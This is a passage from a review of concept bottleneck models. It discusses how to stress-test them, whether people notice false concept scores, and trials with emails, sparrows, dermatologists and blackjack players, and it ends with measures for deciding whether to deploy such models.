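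MixCEM fell below the minimum standard on CIFAR-10, where the concept labels come from CLIP. Its mean area under the ROC curve for concepts was 72.5% there, compared with 93.4% on animal photographs with the full concept list. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the poor corrections to noisy concept labels. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

### What a stress-test report should contain

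A report on the melanoma model should describe each shift separately, including its source and several levels of severity. The shifts should be ones the clinic expects, such as a new camera, poor focus, rulers or a different patient population. For each shift and level, it should give:

- the share of missed melanomas and unnecessary referrals, with the results of an ordinary classifier on the same images
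- the accuracy of every concept score, including whether it stays the same under irrelevant changes and responds when the concept itself changes
- the diagnostic errors after one, two, three and all corrections, with a comparison to a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts

The corrections should come from clinicians who see only the shifted image, since annotations of the clean image would make the task too easy. For deliberate attacks, the report should count those that change the label but barely change the concept scores separately from those that change the scores but not the label. The testers should also know how any defence works, because an attacker might know this too.

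As an invented example, the entry for a new camera might show that the share of melanomas missed rises from 5% to 12%, the accuracy of the streaks score falls from 92% to 70%, and the model still misses 11% of melanomas after three corrections. The clinic would then know that a reviewer with time for only three corrections could not bring the miss rate back near 5%.

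## Whether people understand the explanations and notice errors

A reviewer can correct a false streaks score only if she notices that it is wrong, and most correction experiments did not test whether people notice such errors. To find out, researchers give people tasks with known answers, of which four kinds are common.

- **Predicting the output.** The participant sees an input and an explanation and says what the model will answer. How well people can do this is the model's simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this "forward simulation" from counterfactual simulation, in which the participant has seen the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to an altered version.
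- **Telling right predictions from wrong ones.** The participant judges from the explanation whether the model has made a mistake.
- **Finding a spurious cue.** The participant decides whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a ruler beside a mole.
- **Recognising the concepts.** The participant says which named concepts an image contains. For concepts found automatically in text, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) shows people four highlighted examples and asks which one does not belong.

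People who can predict a model's output from its explanation may not notice when the explanation is wrong. For example, anyone who can do basic arithmetic can calculate the melanoma model's output from its three scores and weights, but the calculation doesn't show whether the streaks score is correct.

Forward simulation also requires a comparison group without explanations. Suppose a dermatologist and a model each diagnose 90% of moles correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If she ignores the explanation and gives her own diagnosis, she will match the model's output in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

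### How many concepts people can check

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how people cope with longer concept lists. The explanations gave each concept a weight, as a linear label head does. One explanation of the prediction "bedroom" added 4.2 for a bed, subtracted 1.5 for a coffee table and included 35 more concepts.

The researchers recruited 125 crowd workers and gave each of them ten photographs of scenes. Depending on their group, participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see. As they marked concepts, the screen updated the scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

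| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Output predicted correctly | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing would give 25% in the third column. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that column from the class that scored highest based on the concepts each participant marked as present. They used only photographs for which the annotated concepts led to the model's actual prediction, so marks that agreed with the annotations would have given 100%. The software did all the arithmetic, so the shortfall of about 35 points came entirely from differences between the participants' marks and the annotations.

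In a second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each would account for the model's predictions. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32 concepts.

That limit mainly reflects what people prefer. Recognition already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts, and nobody did the recognition task with 64. Output prediction was about the same at 8 and 32. A clinic that needs its reviewers to catch false scores has reason to stay well below 32. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) cite this research in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* as their reason for limiting their models to six concepts.

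The participants did not use a CBM. They started from an empty list, whereas a CBM's reviewer checks scores that the detector has already filled in. Checking may be easier, but it may also tempt the reviewer to accept the scores as they are. A dermatologist should also recognise streaks more reliably than a crowd worker recognises household objects in a cluttered photograph. The time needed is harder to reduce. With 32 concepts, participants spent about 1.4 seconds on each. At that pace, the 135 concepts that *AnyBottle* needed for skin lesions would take more than three minutes per image.

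Long lists of concepts may also contain many errors to catch. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts were often harder for a classifier to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. On CUB, the median normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier detects a concept or class, was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistake

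A short, transparent model should make mistakes easier to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who used a linear model to help them estimate New York apartment prices. Within each experiment, participants saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

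Participants who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though they would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused the error, stayed closer to this prediction than participants whose model had hidden weights. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices divided by ten. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who could see the weights again gave worse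 estimates than those whose model hid them, and participants who had no model did best.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted participants from the odd layout. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen flagged unusual apartments, the disadvantage of visible weights nearly disappeared. A clinic could try having the dermatologist record her own findings before the concept scores appear, and flagging images with rare combinations of scores.

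This experiment did not test CBMs either. Its price model resembles a linear label head, but the number of bathrooms is a known fact, whereas a streaks score is a network's estimate. The experiment therefore tested whether people notice when a model gives a wrong answer from accurate inputs. It seems reasonable to expect that a screen full of concept scores and weights would distract people in the same way, but the experiment did not measure how often they would overlook a false score.

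### Wrong predictions that come with an explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell from an explanation that an image classifier is wrong. Its 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, covered four explanation methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that support a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to "prototypes", which are patches of training images, and ProtoTree arranges these matches in a decision tree.

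In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they believed the predictions for CUB birds.

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the species names, and had to pick the correct one. When the model had classified the bird correctly, they succeeded in 71.2% of cases with GradCAM but only 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, their accuracy with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

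Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their studies had no comparison group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have told participants nothing. The results therefore show that the explanations often failed to expose errors, but not that they caused people to believe the wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the design hid how strongly each prototype matched and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people rate very differently.

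One result for ProtoTree is especially relevant to CBMs. Participants understood how a decision tree works, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, but they could not judge the matches between image patches that ProtoTree's decisions depend on. When they looked for a faulty step in its explanations, they judged only 52.8% of its predictions correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing. Their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06).

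*HIVE* did not include CBMs. Named concepts may work better here, because a reviewer can look for streaks in an image but has no name for what two patches are supposed to share. Bogani and colleagues found some support for this. People judging emails that a CBM had misclassified were right 68% of the time when they saw its concepts and 55% when they saw only its label.

### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

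A reviewer can notice that a single prediction is wrong by comparing it with the image. It is harder to notice that a model relies on an irrelevant cue, because the cue may lead to the right prediction for most patients.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a model that, without her knowing, detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag on the x-ray. They ask whether an explanation would alert her. To test this, they trained models to rely on signals, such as a tag or a pattern of stripes, that they had added to the training images of one class.

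They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. One group saw saliency maps, another saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a third saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly an ordinary network's prediction depends on user-defined concepts. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

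| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 when participants had no warning, but no group without a warning rejected it. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept display rejected the model. This is encouraging for concept explanations, though the same participants gave the sound model only a 3.

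The concept display can help only if someone has thought to include the cue as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones when they compared the TCAV results for clinical concepts alone. A CBM's display would also not reveal a ruler that affects the diagnosis only through the streaks score.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion that explanation methods fail to reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare how well different methods reveal them and argues that some may be effective. But even if the explanations of faulty and sound models differ measurably, a person still has to notice the difference and understand why it matters.

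A recent experiment suggests that people can overlook a problem even when a concept explanation reveals it. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants evaluated an AI system from explanations that indicated whether its representation of a scene included the background. Participants did not seem to care whether the background was included, although a system that depends on it may fail when it changes. Furby and colleagues also note that concept explanations underperformed in earlier studies where people used them to find biases and predict outputs.

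### Ratings of clarity and satisfaction

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how much of an explanation was correct and asked participants to predict the AI's decisions. With fully correct explanations, 59% said they understood how the AI worked. When explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, participants predicted its decisions substantially less accurately, but 40% and 37%, respectively, still said they understood it. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct and the participants predicted accurately. A clinic that uses such ratings to judge whether explanations are good cannot assume that the explanations are fully correct.

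People can be satisfied with an explanation that has no useful content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested explanations from an AI adviser on Social Security. Participants, who were unfamiliar with the subject, reported satisfaction with placebo explanations, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test results. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task.

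The *HIVE* participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how they had done. Several said they had expected to do better. Although the explanations had helped them little, participants required an average of 10.9% higher accuracy from a model without explanations before they would prefer it for high-risk uses such as driving.

Ratings can still help early on by showing that clinicians find a display confusing or too slow to use. But a doctor who rates the melanoma display as clear is judging its appearance, and a wrong streaks score looks just as clear as a correct one.

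### Automated stand-ins for human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers look for substitutes. Kim and colleagues compared their GradCAM results with three automatic measures of how well a heatmap marks the object in the image. The measures had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions.

Another approach is to have a language model take the participant's place. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare concept explanations of text classifiers. The language model first reads a description of the task and a summary of the important concepts. It then studies examples with the classifier's predictions and explanations, and finally predicts the classifier's output for new texts. It receives no explanations in this last phase because they could give away the answer. The researchers ran 24,560 experimental settings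 for about $7, but they say such tests do not replace studies with people.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the procedure and found that the language model may do almost as well without the explanations. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%. With only the class names and a task description, the language model scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Adding explanations changed its answers little. For one set of professions, a method that described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" scored exactly the same as one that used "scholarship" and "professor".

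*ConSim* guards against this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that only stated the hidden name, for example by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every real concept method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

They recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, adding this empty explanation as a baseline, and using several language models. One of the four models they tested reversed the usual pattern of small gains from explanations. Some researchers still use a single model as a stand-in for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs, and uses the resulting score to approximate how useful the explanations are to people.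 It also supplies explanations for the test cases, which *ConSim* avoids.

A program that stands in for users may also lack the weaknesses that matter in a clinic. It does not tire of checking 32 concepts or overlook an unusual apartment because the screen is crowded. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs forward simulation with both human users and language models, so the two can be compared. The developers of a melanoma model could compare dermatologists with the program on a few dozen images, some with false concept scores, and use the automated test only if it ranks the displays in the same order as the dermatologists' results do.

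## Whether people decide better with concept explanations

A person may understand a concept explanation, and even notice a mistake in it, without making better decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by having people make decisions with known answers and comparing their accuracy under different kinds of support.

### The comparison a trial needs

A dermatologist who uses the melanoma CBM might benefit from the predicted diagnosis, the concept scores or the ability to change them. A trial can separate their effects by assigning participants at random to four groups:

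- no support, where participants see only the case
- label only, where they also see the model's prediction
- fixed concepts, where they see the prediction and the concepts but cannot change anything
- editable concepts, where they can change the concepts and watch the prediction update

The label-only group matters most for judging the explanation. Without it, researchers may credit the concepts with an improvement that the prediction alone would have produced. The model's accuracy is another useful benchmark, since people who score lower than the model would have done better by copying it.

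Even a fair comparison of overall accuracy can mislead. Let m be the share of cases the model gets right, r the share of its right predictions that people follow, and w the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. For a decision between two options,

accuracy = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − w)

agreement = m × r + (1 − m) × w

Suppose the melanoma model is right on 80% of moles, and a dermatologist follows 90% of its right diagnoses and 50% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.72 + 0.10 = 82%. If a more persuasive display makes her follow the model five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, her accuracy rises to 0.76 + 0.09 = 85%, although she is no better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. If the clinic then buys a new camera and the model is right on only 40% of its photographs, the persuasive display lowers her accuracy from 66% to 65%. A trial therefore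 has to score the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong, because appropriate reliance means following the model often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran this four-group trial twice, with 705 participants in total after exclusions. In one trial, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Each participant judged ten items, of which the model had classified eight correctly. This 80% accuracy was close to the model's test accuracy on the sparrows (81.4%) but well below that on the emails (92.3%). Participants received no feedback, and the instructions included a warning that blind trust in the system could lead to errors.

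Both models predicted the label from six concepts using a linear layer. "Time pressure", for example, counted towards fraud, and "striped chest" towards the Savannah sparrow. The screen showed a blue box for each concept the model had detected and a grey box for each of the others. Participants in the editable group could click a box to switch its concept on or off, which updated the label.

The researchers chose emails as a familiar task with vague concepts and sparrows as an unfamiliar task with visible ones. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 74% of the values for emails and 90% for sparrows.

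| Participants' accuracy | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows, all | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Sparrows, model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

Bogani and colleagues report the 60% in the last row. The other three figures in that row follow from the two rows above, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

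All three groups with support did significantly better than the group without it on emails, but only the two concept groups did on sparrows. Neither concept group did significantly better overall than the label-only group in either trial, so the sparrow result does not show that concepts help more than the label alone. The trials do not rule out such a benefit. On emails, the estimated odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high with fixed concepts as with the label alone, and given the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below 1 to about 1.6.

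The concepts did help with the emails that the model had misclassified, where accuracy was 68% with fixed concepts and 55% with the label alone. The two groups were about equally accurate on the other emails, at roughly 87%, so people who saw the concepts rejected more wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones. But their accuracy on the misclassified emails did not differ significantly from that of people with no support, so the concepts may only have undone harm caused by the label. With editable concepts, the gain over the label alone on these emails was smaller and not significant.

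The sparrow trial did not replicate this result. All the significant differences were on images the model had classified correctly, where every kind of support helped. Compared with the label alone, fixed concepts seem to have made people follow the model's predictions about five percentage points more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong, as in the example of the persuasive display. That would account for the whole rise in the overall score from 79% to 82%. The difference is too small to be sure of, but it is a reason not to read the higher score as better judgement.

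Uneven exclusions also complicate the sparrow comparison. The researchers excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the no-support group, 38 in the label-only group and only nine in the editable group. Those who remained in the first two groups may have been unusually attentive, in which case the trial would understate the benefit of concepts. The results stayed the same when the researchers used only the first 400 participants, whom they had assigned entirely at random, but this check does not correct for the uneven exclusions.

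### Who edited the concepts

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did, 31 of 87 in the email trial and 30 of 86 in the sparrow trial. Overall, participants were more likely to change wrong concept values than right ones, but they left most of the wrong values unchanged. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for sparrows. Even the participants who edited at least once changed only about half of the wrong sparrow values, assuming that non-editors saw as many errors as everyone else.

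In the sparrow task, participants were right in 88% of the trials in which they edited something and 79% of those in which they did not. In the email task, accuracy did not differ significantly between trials with edits (82%) and without (83%). When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never edited in the sparrow task, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, which was only just significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

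This advantage may reflect who chose to edit. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but removing the least active people from only one group breaks that balance. Equally passive people stayed in the label-only group because they had nothing to click on, so their inactivity could not be detected. Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may contribute but doubt that it fully explains the advantage, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails.

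Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. After the exclusion, the odds ratio for a right answer, compared with the label-only group, rose from about 1.4 to 1.9 on sparrows, but it also rose on emails, from about 1.15 to 1.4. The increase on emails is smaller and the result is not significant, but it is in the direction expected from self-selection. A better trial would require everyone in the editable group to confirm or change each concept before answering, and then compare the whole group with the others.

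Another, simpler reason why editing might help on sparrows and not on emails is that correct concepts improve the sparrow model's labels much more. With every annotated concept value correct, the sparrow model's label head identified all 59 test images, compared with 81.4% when it used the predicted values. The email model's label head reached 93% with correct concepts and 92.3% without corrections, so corrections could hardly improve its labels, at least on average over the test emails. Bogani and colleagues recommend CBMs for tasks that people find difficult and whose concepts are easy to identify. Their results fit this recommendation, but the difference in how much corrections could improve the labels might also explain them.

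To make the sparrow concepts easier to understand, the researchers renamed "brown crown" as "crested head" and a concept about the colour of the nape as "warm-coloured eyebrow". The new names describe different features, because a crest is not a colour and the nape is at the back of the neck. The detectors had learned from the original annotations, so a participant who checked for a crest was looking for something the detector had never learned to recognise. Some of the errors on the screen may have come from this renaming.

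In an exploratory analysis, when the model's sparrow label was right, each additional wrong concept cut the estimated odds of following the label by about 28% among participants who could not edit the concepts. There was no such decline among participants who could. The difference between the two groups was barely significant, and neither trend was significant by itself, but it is plausible that people reject a correct label when they see a false reason for it and cannot correct that reason.

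### Dermatologists and blackjack players

A year earlier, Furby and colleagues ran the first trials in which people worked with a CBM on a shared task. They recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, and 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack.

Each of the 12 clinicians diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider to change each one. Some also saw a saliency map for each concept. The model was 88.5% accurate on its test set but only 70% on these photographs. Seven clinicians used the sliders.

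The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, and their diagnoses matched the model's initial ones 77.5% of the time. With m = 0.7, the two formulas above imply that they followed about 90% of the model's right diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones. That is better than blind agreement, but the trial cannot show whether the model improved their decisions, because it had no unaided or label-only group. Accuracy was 81.7% with saliency maps and 75.0% without. It was 78.6% for clinicians who edited and 78.0% for those who did not. Neither difference was significant in such a small sample.

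The blackjack trial had more groups, with 13 people in each. Players received advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. The advice came with no explanation, fixed concepts, editable concepts, or editable concepts with saliency maps. The concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues made one model less accurate by training it on aces and sevens in a different style from the cards in the game. They scored each move against a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the result.

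*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions* contains errors in some of its figures. The discussion of agreement gives the models' task accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are their concept accuracies. Their task accuracies, meaning how often they chose the right move, were 98.9% and 81.3%. In the table of players' accuracy, the rows that should cover all players with the accurate model and all players with the inaccurate model repeat the figures for players without explanations. The paper also gives an average of 83.3% for people who edited, which is lower than the figure for every subgroup it should summarise. This average may have been swapped with the 84.7% given for people who did not edit. The published version has the same errors, so the subgroup figures are a safer guide.

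| Players' accuracy | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, did not edit | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, did not edit | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Fixed concepts improved accuracy over no explanation, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.042 across both models. This is the best evidence in either research project that a concept display improves decisions compared with a prediction alone, but it comes from small groups and a weak test. A two-tailed test, which also allows for concepts doing harm, would give a p-value of about 0.08. Editing brought no significant improvement, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so.

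Every group with the accurate model also did worse than the model alone. Even with fixed concepts, players were wrong on about 9% of their moves, while the model was wrong on about 1%. The main problem here was that people rejected good advice. Furby and colleagues suggest that players may have had their own strategies, but an explanation that produced appropriate reliance would have led them to give those up more often.

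### Why human corrections seldom improved the label

Correcting a model's concepts usually raises its accuracy in simulations that use the true concept values. Furby and colleagues repeated that test with the values their participants entered. The concept scores often became more accurate, but the model's label mostly did not. Only the inaccurate blackjack model clearly benefited.

One reason is that many edits were not meant as corrections. The researchers counted an edit as a correction if the participant changed a concept only once in a case and moved its slider close to 0 or 1. By that definition, 45 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 were not corrections, and participants often made them to see how the model would respond. The final slider position in those cases may not reflect what the person believed. Still, players made about two edits per case when the concepts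 were wrong, and this did not decline over time, so some players were finding real errors.

Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changed the suggested move. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models base their decisions on different concepts. That may be true, but the result could have other causes. A model that already chooses the right move 99% of the time has almost no errors to fix, so nearly any change to its suggested move will be for the worse. The clinicians changed only two or three of the 22 concepts in the photographs they edited, and correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse even when every correction is right. Bogani and colleagues add that sliders encourage intermediate values for concepts that are either present or absent, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten.

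Corrections can work well when the person making them is the best source of the right value. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender whose accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when users edited the profiles it relied on. Those users knew their own interests, but a dermatologist judging from a photograph whether a lesion has streaks can be wrong.

### Melanoma reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose stored images with different kinds of support. Few reader studies test concept explanations. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and about eight of them used written explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

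Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features supporting its diagnosis and marks them in the image. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part in the evaluation. They were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system significantly more, with explanations than with conventional AI. The abstract of Chanda and Hauser's paper lists accuracy among the outcomes assessed, but it reports gains from adding explanations only in confidence and trust.

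The follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and ordinary moles, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

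The explanations may not have caused this gain, because dermatologists always saw them on a second look at the same images. A dermatologist who looks at a difficult mole again may notice something she missed the first time, even without an explanation. A control group that saw the plain AI twice would show how much the second look contributes. The overall figure also combines images the AI got right with those it got wrong, so the improvement could come from dermatologists following the AI more often.

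The study offers only indirect evidence about reliance. Chanda and colleagues tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found more fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) when the dermatologists disagreed with the AI and when lesions were complex. They interpret this as greater mental effort. It suggests that the dermatologists gave disagreements some thought, but a person can look at an explanation for a long time and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

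Chanda and colleagues also departed from a plain CBM by adding an output layer, trained on images with and without concept annotations, to improve the system's accuracy on new images. Researchers therefore need a separate test to establish whether the displayed features determine the system's diagnosis.

### When more trust is a good result

Trust in a model benefits patients only if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, and the same is true of a dermatologist's confidence in her own diagnoses. Both are easy to raise, and higher ratings are often presented as a success. Suppose a dermatologist's average confidence rises from 70% to 85% while her accuracy stays at 80%. If she becomes more confident in her wrong diagnoses too, she may skip the biopsy or second opinion that would have caught them.

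In the sparrow trial, participants were more confident with editable concepts than with no support (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Confidence did not differ between groups in the email trial. Bogani and colleagues compared confidence only across groups, not between right and wrong answers, so the higher confidence in the sparrow trial could be justified or harmful.

Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups with support in either trial. Participants who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues worry that inaccurate concepts undermine trust, but some loss of trust was reasonable here. In the sparrow test set, the "crested head" detector found only 30% of the images annotated as showing one. People who noticed such failures were right to trust the detector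 less, provided they did not also start rejecting correct labels.

Agreement is a more objective measure than a questionnaire, but it has the same weakness. If a model is right on seven of ten moles, a dermatologist who agrees with it seven times may get all ten right, by accepting only the correct diagnoses, or just four, by accepting all three wrong diagnoses and four correct ones.

Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians agreed with its initial diagnosis on 81.8% of the photographs they left unedited and 65.6% of those they edited. The researchers conclude that editing helped clinicians trust the model appropriately, because the second figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But clinicians could agree with the model 70% of the time without agreeing in the cases where it was right. They also chose which photographs to edit, and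 they probably edited more when they already disagreed with the model.

In the blackjack trial, players agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves with edits and 77.1% of moves without. The 86.7% includes matches with any move the model suggested, before or after editing, so a player who wanted to stand and moved the sliders until the model suggested standing would count as agreeing. Players chose the model's initial suggestion on 76.7% of moves with edits, almost the same as without, so the increase may come from players changing the model's answer rather than being persuaded by it.

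A trial can measure reliance more directly if participants record an answer before they see the model's prediction. For example, the model helps a dermatologist if its correct prediction of melanoma makes her change her answer from "benign", and does harm if its wrong prediction of "benign" makes her change her answer from "melanoma". Counting both kinds of change would show whether concept explanations help people tell when to follow the model or only make them follow it more often. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues recorded a first answer for each case, so we can't tell from their results whether a participant relied on the model or would have given the same answer without it.

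## From test results to a decision to deploy

Whether a CBM is good enough to use depends on its job and on the alternatives. A model that supports a dermatologist should help her make better diagnoses than the best other tool would. A model that handles routine cases on its own should save people time without making too many errors.

### Gain and WorkSaved

*Measuring What Matters* reviews 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020 and finds that 72 of them used CUB. Besides its annotation faults, CUB has no clear practical use, because correcting the colour of a bird's wing has little consequence. Four others among the ten most common datasets also lack a clear practical use. Derm7pt and PH2, two collections of melanoma images, appear in only ten and four papers.

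The paper proposes one measure for each of two jobs. For decision support, where an expert makes the final decision, it defines

Gain = accuracy after corrections − accuracy of a black-box model

A rising correction curve does not guarantee a positive Gain. If corrections raise a melanoma model's accuracy from 80% to 86%, but an ordinary classifier reaches 88% on the same images, the Gain is −2 points.

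For automation, the model labels the cases it is confident about and defers the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it labels. Developers set the confidence threshold so that accuracy on those cases reaches a target, such as 99%. The person can review a deferred case in full, or check a few concepts and let the model try again. The measure is

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts that a person checks per case

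Suppose a tax office has 1,000 forms, each of which must meet 27 conditions. The model labels 200 forms by itself, so WorkSaved is 0.20. A clerk then checks two conditions on each of the 800 deferred forms, which allows the model to label 200 more. Coverage rises to 0.40, and subtracting 0.8 × 2 ÷ 27 = 0.06 for the clerk's checks gives a WorkSaved of 0.34.

Both measures weight a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral equally. If 1% of moles are melanomas, a model that calls every mole benign is 99% accurate. It would meet the 99% target without deferring any cases, and its WorkSaved would be 1, the best possible value. A clinic would therefore have to set a separate limit on missed melanomas.

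### Decision support with fictional robots

Few real datasets have reliable concept labels, so *Measuring What Matters* tests both jobs on synthetic data, where the researchers control the concepts and the rule that links them to the label. In the decision-support test, models classify pictures of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from body parts such as head shape, antennae and knees. An expert could see most of these parts but could not easily tell the robot's type. A program corrected concepts only for robots whose predicted type was reasonably likely to change. The table shows the accuracy of a plain CBM, compared with 88% for the black box.

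| Concept list and reviewer | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right list, perfect reviewer | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right list, reviewer 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| List made from a sample, perfect reviewer | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| List made from a sample, reviewer 80% accurate | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |

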